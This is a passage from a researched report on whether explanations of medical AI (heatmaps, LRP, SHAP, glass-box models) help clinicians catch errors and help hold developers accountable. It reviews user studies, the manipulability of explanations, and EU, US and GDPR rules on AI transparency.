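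In the first study, one group saw only the suggested grades, another could also open the heatmap, and a third could open both the heatmap and a list of attributes such as the shape and margin of the abnormality. In the second study, everyone had access to the grades, heatmap and attributes, and some groups first watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses, or both. The radiologists tended to follow both correct and incorrect suggestions in every condition, and neither the explanations nor the videos made much difference.

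An expert drew these heatmaps, so they could mark a sensible area even if the suggested grade was wrong. The experiment found that plausible heatmaps like these give doctors little protection against AI errors. It can't show whether doctors would do better with a faithful map of a network that had relied on the wrong area. Radiologists also had to click a button to see the heatmap, so the experiment measures the effect of making it available, and some may not have looked at it closely.

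Results from controlled readings may not carry over to a busy hospital. Carlile, Hurt and colleagues (2020) deployed a network in an emergency department to detect COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays, with Grad-CAM heatmaps. Ud Din and colleagues report that the model was accurate, but the 45 participating physicians did not change their diagnoses. Doctors who ignore an AI system can't benefit from its advice or be misled by it, so this deployment provides little evidence about catching errors. Doctors did use the AI in a three-centre study of narrowed neck arteries, also in clinical use, which reported a significant improvement in diagnosis.

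### Explanations of doses and risk scores

Other experiments have tested explanations of advice based on patient records and measurements, where the inputs have names.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 19 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, monitors and a nurse. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw a safe or unsafe recommendation from a fictional AI system and could change their doses. A screen showed the recommendation with four explanations: training examples, differences in the estimated value of actions, mortality, and the importance of each input.

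The physicians' gaze fixated on the screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the difference came from looking at the recommendation. Fixations on each explanation averaged 94 for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice, but the sample was too small to tell whether this difference was real. The physicians' final vasopressor doses differed from unsafe advice by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute and from safe advice by 0.04, so they seem to have rejected much of the unsafe advice on vasopressors. For fluids, the differences were about the same for safe and unsafe advice. Every physician saw all four explanations, so there is no way to tell whether the explanations contributed to the rejections.

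The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but their ratings did not correlate with where they looked. They rated the training examples only 1.4, yet looked at them more than at any other explanation, relative to the space each took up. Gaze is an imperfect measure too, since people may look longest at what confuses them.

In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) tested CORONET, a tool that helps decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. Its random forest gives each patient a score from 0 to 3, and the tool recommends admission above 1. Twenty-three health professionals assessed five invented patients with the score alone, then another five with the score and an explanation. The explanation included a chart of earlier patients' scores and outcomes, and bars showing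 each feature's SHAP value.

The team had designed one patient in each set so that the tool would wrongly recommend discharge. Both needed admission because of complications linked to recent chemotherapy, which CORONET doesn't consider. The share of participants who overrode the bad advice was 35% without the explanation and 52% with it. The explanation may not have caused the difference, because the two figures come from different patients, whom everyone saw in the same order. The second patient may have been easier, or participants may have become warier with practice.

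Explanations may make people hastier in some cases and more careful in others. When participants agreed with the tool, they took a median of 38 seconds with the explanation and 48 without it. When they disagreed, they took 84 seconds with it and 61 without it, although that difference was not significant. Wysocki and colleagues think the explanation may reassure people who already agree with the tool and make others reflect longer. On average, it did not improve trust, satisfaction or understanding. Participants' understanding of when and why the tool was wrong did not change for 57% of them and worsened for 17%.

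### Shuffled explanations

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, gave doctors explanations that were false. Their neural network recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, and a method related to SHAP assigns a contribution to each feature and each pair of features. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases under three conditions, at least a week apart: without AI, with the recommended dose, and with the dose and its explanation. Three specialists agreed on the reference doses.

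| | No AI | Recommended dose | Dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (units of insulin) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

Adding the explanation to the recommended dose reduced error further, but not significantly. Only the less experienced clinicians were significantly more accurate with the explanation than without AI, but both groups became more confident.

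In ten cases, the team shuffled the features and their contributions, and experts confirmed that the resulting explanations made no medical sense. The team did not tell the clinicians about the change. The recommended doses stayed the same, so ignoring the explanations would have done no harm. Yet the earlier benefits shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for less experienced clinicians. The team measured benefit with a score that combines accuracy and confidence, so the drop could partly reflect justified doubt about a strange explanation.

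The experiment shows that clinicians took the explanations into account. It doesn't show that explanations help them catch wrong doses, because the team falsified only the explanations. Testing that would require pairing a wrong recommended dose with an explanation that accurately describes how the network reached it.

The genuine explanations may not have been faithful to the network either. Three doctors had reviewed earlier versions, and the team added mathematical constraints until the explanations fitted medical knowledge. For example, a fall in blood sugar could no longer appear as a reason to raise the insulin dose. The share of experts' chosen features that appeared in the explanations' top ten rose from 58.6% to 80.6%. But the constraints changed only the explanations, not the network. If the network did raise a dose because blood sugar had fallen, the constrained explanation would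 hide this dangerous error from the doctor.

### Giving doctors something to compare

The two positive safety tests in the review came from overlapping teams led by Federico Cabitza, and neither simply added a heatmap to a single answer. In *From oracular to judicial* (2025), the AI system showed ten clinicians evidence both for and against a diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues report that the clinicians were more accurate than with the usual single prediction, and that their trust better matched whether the system was right.

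In *Never tell me the odds* (2024), the accuracy of 16 clinicians rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when they saw similar cases. The team calls this design "frictional" because it deliberately makes the doctor do some of the work. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that both designs help by making doctors weigh alternatives. That is plausible, but the designs could also help by giving doctors less of a definite answer to copy. An experiment could separate these explanations by withholding the AI's answer without offering any cases or arguments.

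Such designs also need testing on cases where the AI is right. Suppose a system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and a new display helps doctors catch 10 more of those errors. If it also makes them wrongly reject 2% of the 950 correct answers, they lose 19 correct diagnoses to gain 10. The more accurate the system, the lower the rate of wrongful rejection must be for the display to help overall.

Counterfactual images also offer a comparison, but the evidence from radiologists is weaker than that from the lay experiment. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) asked two radiologists to rate their confidence in 240 predictions, half of them false positives. They rated each prediction once with three gradient-based heatmaps and once with a short looping video in which the features behind the prediction gradually disappeared. On a five-point scale, their confidence in correct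 predictions was 0.15 points higher with the videos than with the heatmaps. Their confidence in false positives, which ideally would have fallen, was 0.04 points higher, a difference well within chance.

The videos did expose some individual errors. When the network mistook an implanted port for a mass, the port shrank in the video, showing what the network had responded to. One radiologist also suspected that the network was detecting collapsed lungs from the chest tubes used to treat them. These observations are useful to developers, who can test them, even though the videos didn't make the radiologists more sceptical of false positives on average.

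### Why trust can rise without better error detection

Explanations can help clinicians catch errors only if clinicians trust the AI less when it is wrong than when it is right. Most studies measure only how much clinicians trust it in general. An explanation that makes every prediction more convincing, as the prototypes and feature scores did, will do well on that measure without helping them tell good advice from bad.

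Whether an explanation can expose an error depends partly on what went wrong. The biased pneumonia model used an irrelevant feature, which a faithful heatmap could show. When the AI mistook a harmless variation in a vessel for an aneurysm, it had found a real feature but misjudged it, so a heatmap would probably have highlighted the same place a radiologist would check. CORONET's errors came from information the model didn't use, and a chart of the inputs it did use has no bar for the missing information. A doctor could notice the omission only if they already had the missing fact in mind.

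Checking also takes time and knowledge. Sánchez suggests that AI has worked best in tasks like mammography and colonoscopy because a doctor can easily check a marked spot by looking at it. Checking a whole diagnosis can take as much reasoning as making one. Busy doctors may instead assume the system is sound because it gives a detailed explanation, a possibility that Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also raise. Less experienced doctors have the most to gain from good advice but are also the least able to recognise a bad explanation, as the shuffled insulin explanations showed.

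### What carries over to LRP

The findings on automation bias apply whatever explanation a hospital adds, because they describe how doctors respond to the advice itself. The results of the experiment with hand-drawn heatmaps probably apply to relevance maps too, at least in part. The hand-drawn maps didn't depend on any algorithm, and a relevance map that highlighted the same sensible area would give a radiologist much the same information.

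The results for Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad are a weaker guide to how LRP would perform. Grad-CAM maps are coarse, while an LRP map can show finer detail and distinguish positive from negative relevance. This might help a radiologist see that a network had responded to the edge of a rib, or it might add clutter and lead the radiologist to misread the negative areas. The SHAP experiments are closest to LRP on patient records, where LRP, like SHAP, would give each named input a positive or negative contribution.

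A display could also use LRP to compare two diagnoses, with one map for pneumonia and another for heart failure. But the developer would have to avoid using α = 1 and β = 0 in every layer, because that can make the two maps almost identical.

No experiment has yet tested whether LRP helps clinicians catch wrong advice. A good one could follow the design of Jabbour and colleagues, showing clinicians relevance maps from a network whose bias the researchers have confirmed by editing the images. It should also show one group maps from a randomized network, to separate the effect of the information in the map from the effect of seeing any map.

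An experiment on relevance maps would also have to be large. The original experiment had 457 clinicians, and its confidence interval extended about 5 percentage points on either side of the estimate. If relevance maps recovered 2.3 points of accuracy, as the heatmaps in that experiment seemed to, the same design would need roughly 2,100 clinicians to have even a 50% chance of detecting the effect.

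## Do people catch more errors when the model itself is transparent?

One argument for glass-box models is that people who can follow a calculation should be able to see where it goes wrong. If a risk score adds points for a fast heart rate, a nurse who knows the patient has just climbed the stairs can discount those points. But following a calculation also takes attention away from the patient, and people may trust a calculation too much because it is easy to follow. Finding out which effect is stronger requires an experiment that gives people the same predictions with the model's workings either visible or hidden.

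### Apartment prices with a visible formula

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments of this kind, publishing their hypotheses before they collected the data. The task was not medical. The 3,800 participants, laypeople recruited online, estimated apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression.

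In the main comparison, some people saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models' rounded predictions matched for all but one test apartment.

Anyone who saw the formula could have found its flaw. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 above the same apartment with one bathroom. The team saved an apartment like this for the end of the test.

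People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so they had understood it. But they didn't follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't.

| Experiment | People | What the team changed | Correction of the inflated price |
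|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Weaker with a visible formula |
| 2 | 750 | Divided prices by ten, to match typical US prices | Weaker with a visible formula |
| 3 | 1,000 | Asked for people's own estimates before showing them the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Warned half of the people that the apartment was unusual | Weaker with a visible formula, but only without the warning |

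The effect was modest. In the three experiments that found one, the reported test statistics imply a difference of about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. Anchoring is another possible explanation. In the first two experiments, people guessed the model's prediction and then saw their guess while estimating the price. Those with the formula guessed the inflated figure more accurately, which may have raised their estimates. But the effect remained in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing step, so this kind of anchoring can't be the whole explanation. The warning removed the effect, which fits the distraction explanation.

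In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula guessed the model's predictions less accurately than people who saw no formula, and their own price estimates were the least accurate of all. The team had not planned this comparison, but the result is a concern for medicine, where a point score can easily have 15 variables.

Doctors know far more about patients than these participants knew about apartments, so they might notice an unusual case without a warning. The experiments also used only one kind of model. They are still good evidence that understanding a formula doesn't automatically help people catch its errors.

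### Data scientists and a spike at age 38

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company as they examined a model that uses census data to predict whether someone has a high income. Six used the curves of an additive model, and five used SHAP charts of a model built from boosted trees.

The team had set up six common problems for them to find. For one, it changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might do to fill in missing values. This produced a sharp spike at 38 in the model's predictions. The flat heart-rate curve that exposed miscoded records in the pneumonia data was the same kind of clue. Caruana worked on both studies.

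Only 4 of the 11 questioned the spike, even though the team counted any sign of confusion or suspicion. One person using the additive model said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, the data scientists noticed 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the displays at 5.6 out of 7.

A survey of another 197 people with machine-learning experience found that they read the additive model's displays more accurately and with less effort than the SHAP charts. But fewer than 6% could accurately describe what the scores meant, whichever display they saw.

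The team showed some people in the survey displays with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, and the drop was larger with the additive model. However, they were no more likely to voice suspicions about the data or the model, and they rated the model as equally ready for use.

Everyone in both parts of the study had one of the two tools. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added a group with no tool in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They asked 119 practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a model of the same census data.

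| What people used | Correct answers | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation tool | 59.2% | 19.7 |
| Additive-model curves | 44.2% | 3.9 |
| SHAP charts | 42.4% | 4.6 |
| Interactive dashboard for the additive model | 40.9% | 3.3 |
| Interactive tool with SHAP | 41.7% | 4.6 |

Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so random guessing would score 40%. The groups with tools scored barely higher, though the team had designed some wrong options to be tempting. People without a tool had to find or write code to examine the model, and they took four to six times as long to answer.

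The additive model did no better than SHAP, and both seem to have led people to take the first plausible answer from a chart. This makes it doubtful that a readable model protects against hasty reading, although the questions tested understanding of the data and the model, not whether people could catch wrong predictions.

### What clinicians did with trees and Bayesian networks

The 86% compliance rate in the review by Ud Din and colleagues comes from a study that included a glass-box model. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians in Pavia to each assess ten real COVID-19 patients who had needed either a hospital bed or care at home. For each patient, the clinicians saw a SHAP chart, a decision tree from the program AraucanaXAI, and a Bayesian network.

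Only the Bayesian network was a glass-box model. The SHAP chart and the AraucanaXAI tree explained a separate black box made of boosted trees. AraucanaXAI takes patients similar to the one in question, adds artificial ones, and grows a small tree that imitates the black box's answers for them. The tree's answer matched the black box's for 48 of the 50 patients in the study. For the other two, a doctor who followed the tree would have reached a different answer from the prediction it was meant to explain.

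The researchers chose half of the patients because the AI had misclassified them. Ten clinicians judged ten patients each and agreed with the AI in 86 of the 100 judgements (86%). Even if they accepted all 50 correct predictions, they also accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones (72%).

That is a high rate, but "wrong" here means that the prediction differed from what the hospital did with the patient during the pandemic. Interviews with two of the clinicians suggested that the misclassified patients were harder to judge and probably borderline, so agreeing with the AI may sometimes have been reasonable.

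The study can't show whether the Bayesian network helped or hurt, because the clinicians saw all three explanations before saying whether they agreed with the prediction, and no group worked without explanations. They rated the network the hardest to understand and the least useful for making a decision, and they preferred SHAP overall. Bergomi and colleagues think the training video may not have prepared the clinicians well enough for the network. The trauma study by Kyrimi and colleagues couldn't measure error detection either.

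Physicians may have good reason to distrust trees and rules that only approximate another model. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, designers showed physicians rules that approximated a system for setting ventilators. The physicians unanimously recommended leaving the rules out of the interface, partly because inexperienced staff might learn incorrect rules from them. One physician wrote "False security." A tree that makes the predictions itself doesn't approximate another model, though its rules can still be medically wrong.

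### Reliance on a prototype network

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, measured more directly whether clinicians followed advice when they should. Nine sonographers and one doctor estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images, first unaided, then with a network's prediction, and finally with the prediction and an explanation. The network was prototype-based, so it was only partly readable.

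Nicolson and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate if a clinician followed the network when its estimate was better than their own, or didn't follow it when it was worse. Reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of estimates with the prediction alone and 69.2% with the explanation, a difference well within chance. The average error fell from 23.5 days unaided to 15.7 with the prediction and 14.3 with the explanation, but the second drop was not significant either. Clinicians nevertheless became slightly more confident.

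Participants varied widely around these averages. One participant's agreement with the network rose from 49% to 98% when the explanations appeared, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some made larger errors with the explanations than without them. Nothing the researchers knew about participants beforehand, including their experience, predicted who would benefit.

The network's average error was only 9.4 days, so clinicians had more to gain from accepting its advice than from catching its mistakes. With the explanations, they ignored better advice more than twice as often as they followed worse advice. Sonographers also don't normally estimate age by eye. A test using a familiar task and a network that makes more errors would better show whether prototypes help clinicians catch mistakes.

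### Additive models, regressions and clinical rules

In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) found that doctors could interpret the models' curves correctly and felt confident doing so, although complex curves were harder. Reading a curve correctly is necessary for finding a mistake in it but not sufficient, since the data scientists who accepted the spike at 38 had also read their curve correctly.

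Studies of regression models have mostly measured trust. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tested explanations of QCancer, a regression tool that estimates cancer risk, on the general public and medical students. Participants tended to prefer text explanations to charts. Rago and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which showing British general practitioners the weight of each feature did not increase their trust in the tool or their use of its advice.

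Even a regression can be confusing, as one of their examples shows. An invented patient has a 31.9% risk of cancer of the stomach or gullet, and the explanation lists the leave-one-out effects of six features, including 30.8 percentage points for difficulty swallowing and 28.7 for age. The six effects total about 108 points, more than three times the patient's risk, because each feature matters more when the others are present. Each figure is correct, but a doctor who expects them to add up to the patient's risk will misread the list.

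*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared AI advice with a clinical prediction rule. Participants detected 10% of infections with the rule and about 60% with the AI and supporting information. The two tools differed in the quality of their advice as well as in how readable they were, so this comparison isn't a fair test of transparency.

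### Auditing a model and using it on a ward

An expert who audits a model before release looks for faults that could affect any patient, has time to discuss each part, and can change the model. A clinician who uses the model has to decide whether a single prediction is wrong for a single patient.

Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, describe an audit of an additive model that predicts which patients will return to intensive care within three days. To keep the audit manageable, the team limited the model to 80 single-feature curves and 20 terms for pairs of features. Two senior physicians and the model's developer agreed in advance on what would count as a problem. They then reviewed all 100 terms one by one and removed those they considered problematic.

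The final model used 67 features and had an AUC of 0.680, compared with 0.681 for an earlier version with 80 curves, so the removals barely reduced accuracy by this measure. A black-box boosted-tree model reached 0.665. The audit shows that doctors can inspect a whole model of this size and act on what they find, as the doctors who recognised the asthma effect had done. But nobody had planted known errors in the model, so there is no way to tell what share of its faults the team caught.

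The apartment experiments show the same contrast. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues were looking for a weakness in the model, and they could easily see from its formula that it overvalued extra bathrooms. They designed their unusual apartments to exploit this. Participants were trying to price the apartments, and those who could see the formula were worse at correcting the resulting error than those who couldn't.

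A clinician on a ward is more like the participants. The two clinicians Bergomi and colleagues interviewed averaged 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and 20 to 30 seconds on each Bayesian network, which is too little time to question a probability table. Some clinicians don't want to examine the model at all. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of healthcare professionals' views, quotes a resident physician who said, "I don't really need to know how the algorithm works." In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a nurse wanted help sorting through information and finding a clear direction when cognitively overloaded.

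The data scientists could explore their model freely and still missed most of its problems, so having time is not enough for an audit to succeed. The intensive-care team had medical knowledge and agreed criteria, and its members had to justify their decisions to one another. These are plausible reasons for its better result, but no experiment has compared the two ways of working.

For people using a model under time pressure, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the formula until users ask for it, having them make their own estimate first, and warning them about unusual cases. The warning has the best support, because the team randomly assigned who saw it and it improved people's corrections. But the researchers chose the unusual apartments themselves. A hospital system would have to detect unusual patients automatically, and if it raised too many false alarms, clinicians would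 probably ignore the warnings.

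## Do explanations help hold developers accountable?

The developer of a medical AI system is accountable if it owes an account of its conduct to someone who can check that account and impose consequences. The political scientist Mark Bovens gave a similar definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). That person might be a regulator, a judge, or a hospital manager who can cancel a contract. Showing a clinician an explanation doesn't meet this definition, because the clinician usually can't check it against the network and has no power over the developer.

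Suppose a network classifies a scan as healthy and the patient turns out to have had cancer. An investigator who wants to know whether the developer was at fault needs at least four things:

| What the investigator needs | In this case | Help from a relevance map | Help from a published glass-box model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The scan, the output and a way to rerun the system | None, since making a map already requires the network's weights | Anyone can rerun the model |
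| A record of the version used | The weights, threshold and software on the day of the scan | None, unless the hospital saved these too | Anyone can check which version gives the recorded score |
| Evidence of harm | Signs that earlier treatment would have helped, and the rate at which the system misses such cancers | None | None |
| A standard to judge by | The miss rate that the developer promised or a regulator accepted | None | None |

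Without an agreed standard, a complaint can fail even if the investigator has everything else. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) describes a review of models that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The models used 44 different definitions of the condition. Most of their developers claimed to follow the same international guideline, but most of the definitions left out urine output, which is the guideline's best indicator of how patients will fare. Even "patient weight" could mean a measured, estimated or ideal weight. If such a model misses a patient, the developer can reply that the patient didn't have the condition as the model defines it, and publishing the model's parameters or a heatmap would not settle the dispute.

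### Europe's AI Act

As of December 2026, the EU and US rules described here mostly require information about a system's purpose, limits and performance. They leave the method of explanation open and do not require a heatmap or a glass-box model.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places most of its duties on high-risk systems. Medical AI can fall into this class in two ways. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that an AI-enabled device is high-risk if medical-device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most such devices. Annex I of the Act lists the relevant product laws. Medical AI can also be high-risk if it is put to one of the sensitive uses listed in *Annex III*, which include emergency triage, decisions on eligibility for public healthcare, and the pricing of health insurance. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke,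 the European Commission's draft guidelines count software that prioritises patients in an emergency department as high-risk, but not software that manages appointments.

The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its deployer, such as a hospital, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The developer must provide instructions stating the system's purpose, tested accuracy and known risks, but the instructions must cover any ability to explain the output only "where applicable". The wording doesn't settle whether a well-tested network without any explanation feature complies. A developer could argue that it does, and a hospital could reply that nobody can interpret a bare probability appropriately.

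*Article 14* requires developers to make human oversight possible. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it when necessary. The article mentions interpretation tools as an example of what could help with interpretation, so developers could provide a heatmap, but they don't have to.

Neither article applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe complains that industrial AI got an exemption while medical devices did not. But the amendment lets the Commission limit these duties where device law already protects patients equally well. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify the details, so the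 duties that eventually apply to devices could be narrower.

Older products get an exemption. If a company first sells a scan-reading network in July 2028, it can keep selling the same model for years without meeting either article, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Medical-device law still applies to all of these products.

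The Act also gives people a right to an explanation, but most patients will not be able to use it for a diagnosis. Under *Article 86*, someone affected by a decision can ask for a clear account of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The deployer, not the developer, has to provide it. The right covers only the uses in Annex III, so it excludes a diagnostic device that is high-risk solely because of device law. In the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the right applies from the general starting date of August 2026. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk start only in December 2027, so the right probably has little practical effect before then.

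Developers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the July amendment specifies that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

### A refused phone contract

EU data-protection law has so far produced a more specific standard for explanations than the AI Act. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was actually good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved, and a second court asked the EU's highest court what the company had to provide.

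In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that a company that had assessed a customer's credit automatically must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests telling her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company thinks the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the competent authority or court, which then decides how much the customer can see.

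Publishing a glass-box model isn't enough to meet this standard. In the invented risk score used earlier, each decade of age above 40 adds 2 points and smoking adds 10. Giving a 70-year-old smoker this formula would probably fall short. It would be much better to tell the patient that they scored 16, that the cut-off was 12, and that a non-smoker of the same age would have scored 6. A relevance map divides up the score but doesn't show what would have changed the decision. Leave-one-out effects come closer to what the court suggested.

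The ruling concerns decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so it may not cover a diagnosis that a doctor has considered and signed. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. The ruling might therefore cover a hospital that sends patients home whenever their score is below a threshold.

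### American rules on decision support

In the United States, developers' accountability depends heavily on whether their software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law excludes some decision-support software from that category, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exemption. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the split between "device" software, which the FDA regulates, and "non-device" software, which it does not.

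Software has to meet four criteria to avoid FDA regulation as a device. Software that analyses images or signals tends to fail the first, according to the training provider CITI Program, so the FDA would normally regulate a commercial network that reads brain scans. The other three require the software to use medical information, support a clinician's decision, and let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations.

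The FDA's recommendations for meeting that last criterion don't call for a glass-box model, even though the criterion itself seems to. The law firm Frier Levitt lists them as the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs, and a plain-language description of how the developer built and validated the algorithm. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA now also considers under this criterion whether the decision is time-critical, since a clinician in a hurry may have no chance to review anything. Covington adds that the guidance doesn't address proprietary algorithms.

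Under these rules, a better explanation can reduce official scrutiny. A readable point score that meets all four criteria needs no FDA review as a device, so the clinician has to catch errors that a regulator might otherwise have looked for. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* reports that the new version also makes it easier for exempt software to give a single recommendation. The experiments on visible formulas give little reason to expect clinicians to catch these errors reliably. The few designs that seemed to help used other methods, such as presenting evidence for and against a diagnosis.

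Separate rules cover certified health software, mainly electronic record systems. From January 2025, the US health department's HTI-1 rule, finalised in December 2023, required certified systems to show users 31 facts about each predictive tool supplied with them. They include the tool's inputs, its intended and inappropriate uses, how the developer checked it for fairness, and how well it performed. If nobody has validated the tool on outside data, the system can just show that this information is unavailable. The rule doesn't require the weights, a heatmap or a readable model. In December 2025, the department proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of a wider effort to reduce regulation.

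*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025), which reports on an expert group that Britain's device regulator convened, recommends choosing an interpretable model if it performs about as well as a black box. In the paper's demonstration, which predicted heart attacks from 10,000 synthetic patient records, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.90 and a neural network only 0.80. A random forest reached 0.96, so a regulator applying the recommendation would still have to decide whether logistic regression, at 0.06 lower, performs "about as well". Developers are also free to ignore the recommendation.

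### Why a developer's own explanation is weak evidence

A developer accused of selling a faulty system has an interest in how the explanation looks. It also controls the network and chooses the explanation method and the cases to show. Its explanation therefore deserves about as much weight as any other statement by a party to a dispute.

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues made changes to images that were too small for people to notice. The network's output barely changed, but the heatmap now resembled an unrelated target picture. LRP was among the methods they manipulated. They traced the problem to the sharp curvature of the function a network computes, and found that smoothing the network while calculating the explanation made the heatmap harder to manipulate.

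That attack alters the patient's image, which a developer would rarely have a chance to do after an injury. Altering the network is more practical. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) retrained image networks so that their heatmaps, again including those from LRP, became misleading while accuracy fell only slightly.

A developer can change a model's explanation without changing its predictions. Suppose a hospital's risk score adds 3 points for patients without private insurance, and all of these patients, and nobody else, attend Clinic A. The developer could replace the insurance input with one for Clinic A attendance. Every patient would keep the same score, but LRP would now assign the 3 points to the clinic and none to insurance. The new explanation is faithful because the model does use the clinic. Someone looking for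 discrimination by insurance status would find no sign of it in the LRP map or the model's published formula. Comparing the scores of patients with and without private insurance would reveal the gap in both versions.

A developer can also get a favourable explanation without tampering with anything. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, consider disputes in which the people giving and receiving an explanation have opposing interests. Methods such as LIME and SHAP often give different explanations for the same prediction, and each has settings that change its results. There is usually no correct explanation to compare them with, so a company can pick the one that suits it, and an outsider would struggle to prove that the choice was unreasonable.

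LRP offers the same opportunity. In the earlier two-input network, LRP-0 gave x1 no relevance, while the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 ranked it above x2. A company accused of relying improperly on x1 could present the LRP-0 map. If the accusation concerned x2, it could present the map from the other rule and say that x1 mattered more. Both rules are published and have respectable defenders. Developers may also do something similar with good intentions, as when the insulin-dosing network's developers constrained its explanations to fit medical knowledge.

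### What auditors can do with access

These objections apply mainly to explanations that a developer chooses and presents. An auditor who has the weights can run LRP independently and choose the propagation rule before seeing any maps. The auditor can also compare maps for two classes, randomize the network, and edit the highlighted regions to see whether the output changes. Together, these checks would make manipulation much harder to hide. The Graz team that traced an Alzheimer's classifier's apparent success partly to skull stripping had this access because it trained the networks itself.

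European regulators will have some of the access they need. Article 74 of the AI Act gives them full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and test data, as far as their work requires. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have failed or been exhausted. The article doesn't mention trained weights, which are needed to run LRP. Annex VII does let the bodies that certify products inspect a trained model and its parameters, but only after other reasonable means have been exhausted.

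The order of these steps is sensible, because an auditor can often learn more from documentation and test data than from the weights. With the test data, the auditor can count errors by hospital, scanner or age group and check the developer's accuracy figures. If the counts show that the network fails on images from one scanner, a relevance map might then help explain why. The main drawback for patients is that regulators have to keep what they obtain confidential, so an injured patient may never learn what an audit found.

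### A kidney equation, a sepsis alert and a cost score

Three well-known American cases show how faults in medical algorithms have come to light in practice. None of them involved medical images or LRP.

Doctors use a patient's creatinine, age and sex to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A widely used equation from 2009 also multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, and its predecessor from 1999 used a factor of about 1.2. This could delay a transplant, because American candidates can begin to build up waiting time once their estimate falls to 20. The 2009 factor raised an estimate of 18 to 20.9, just above that threshold.

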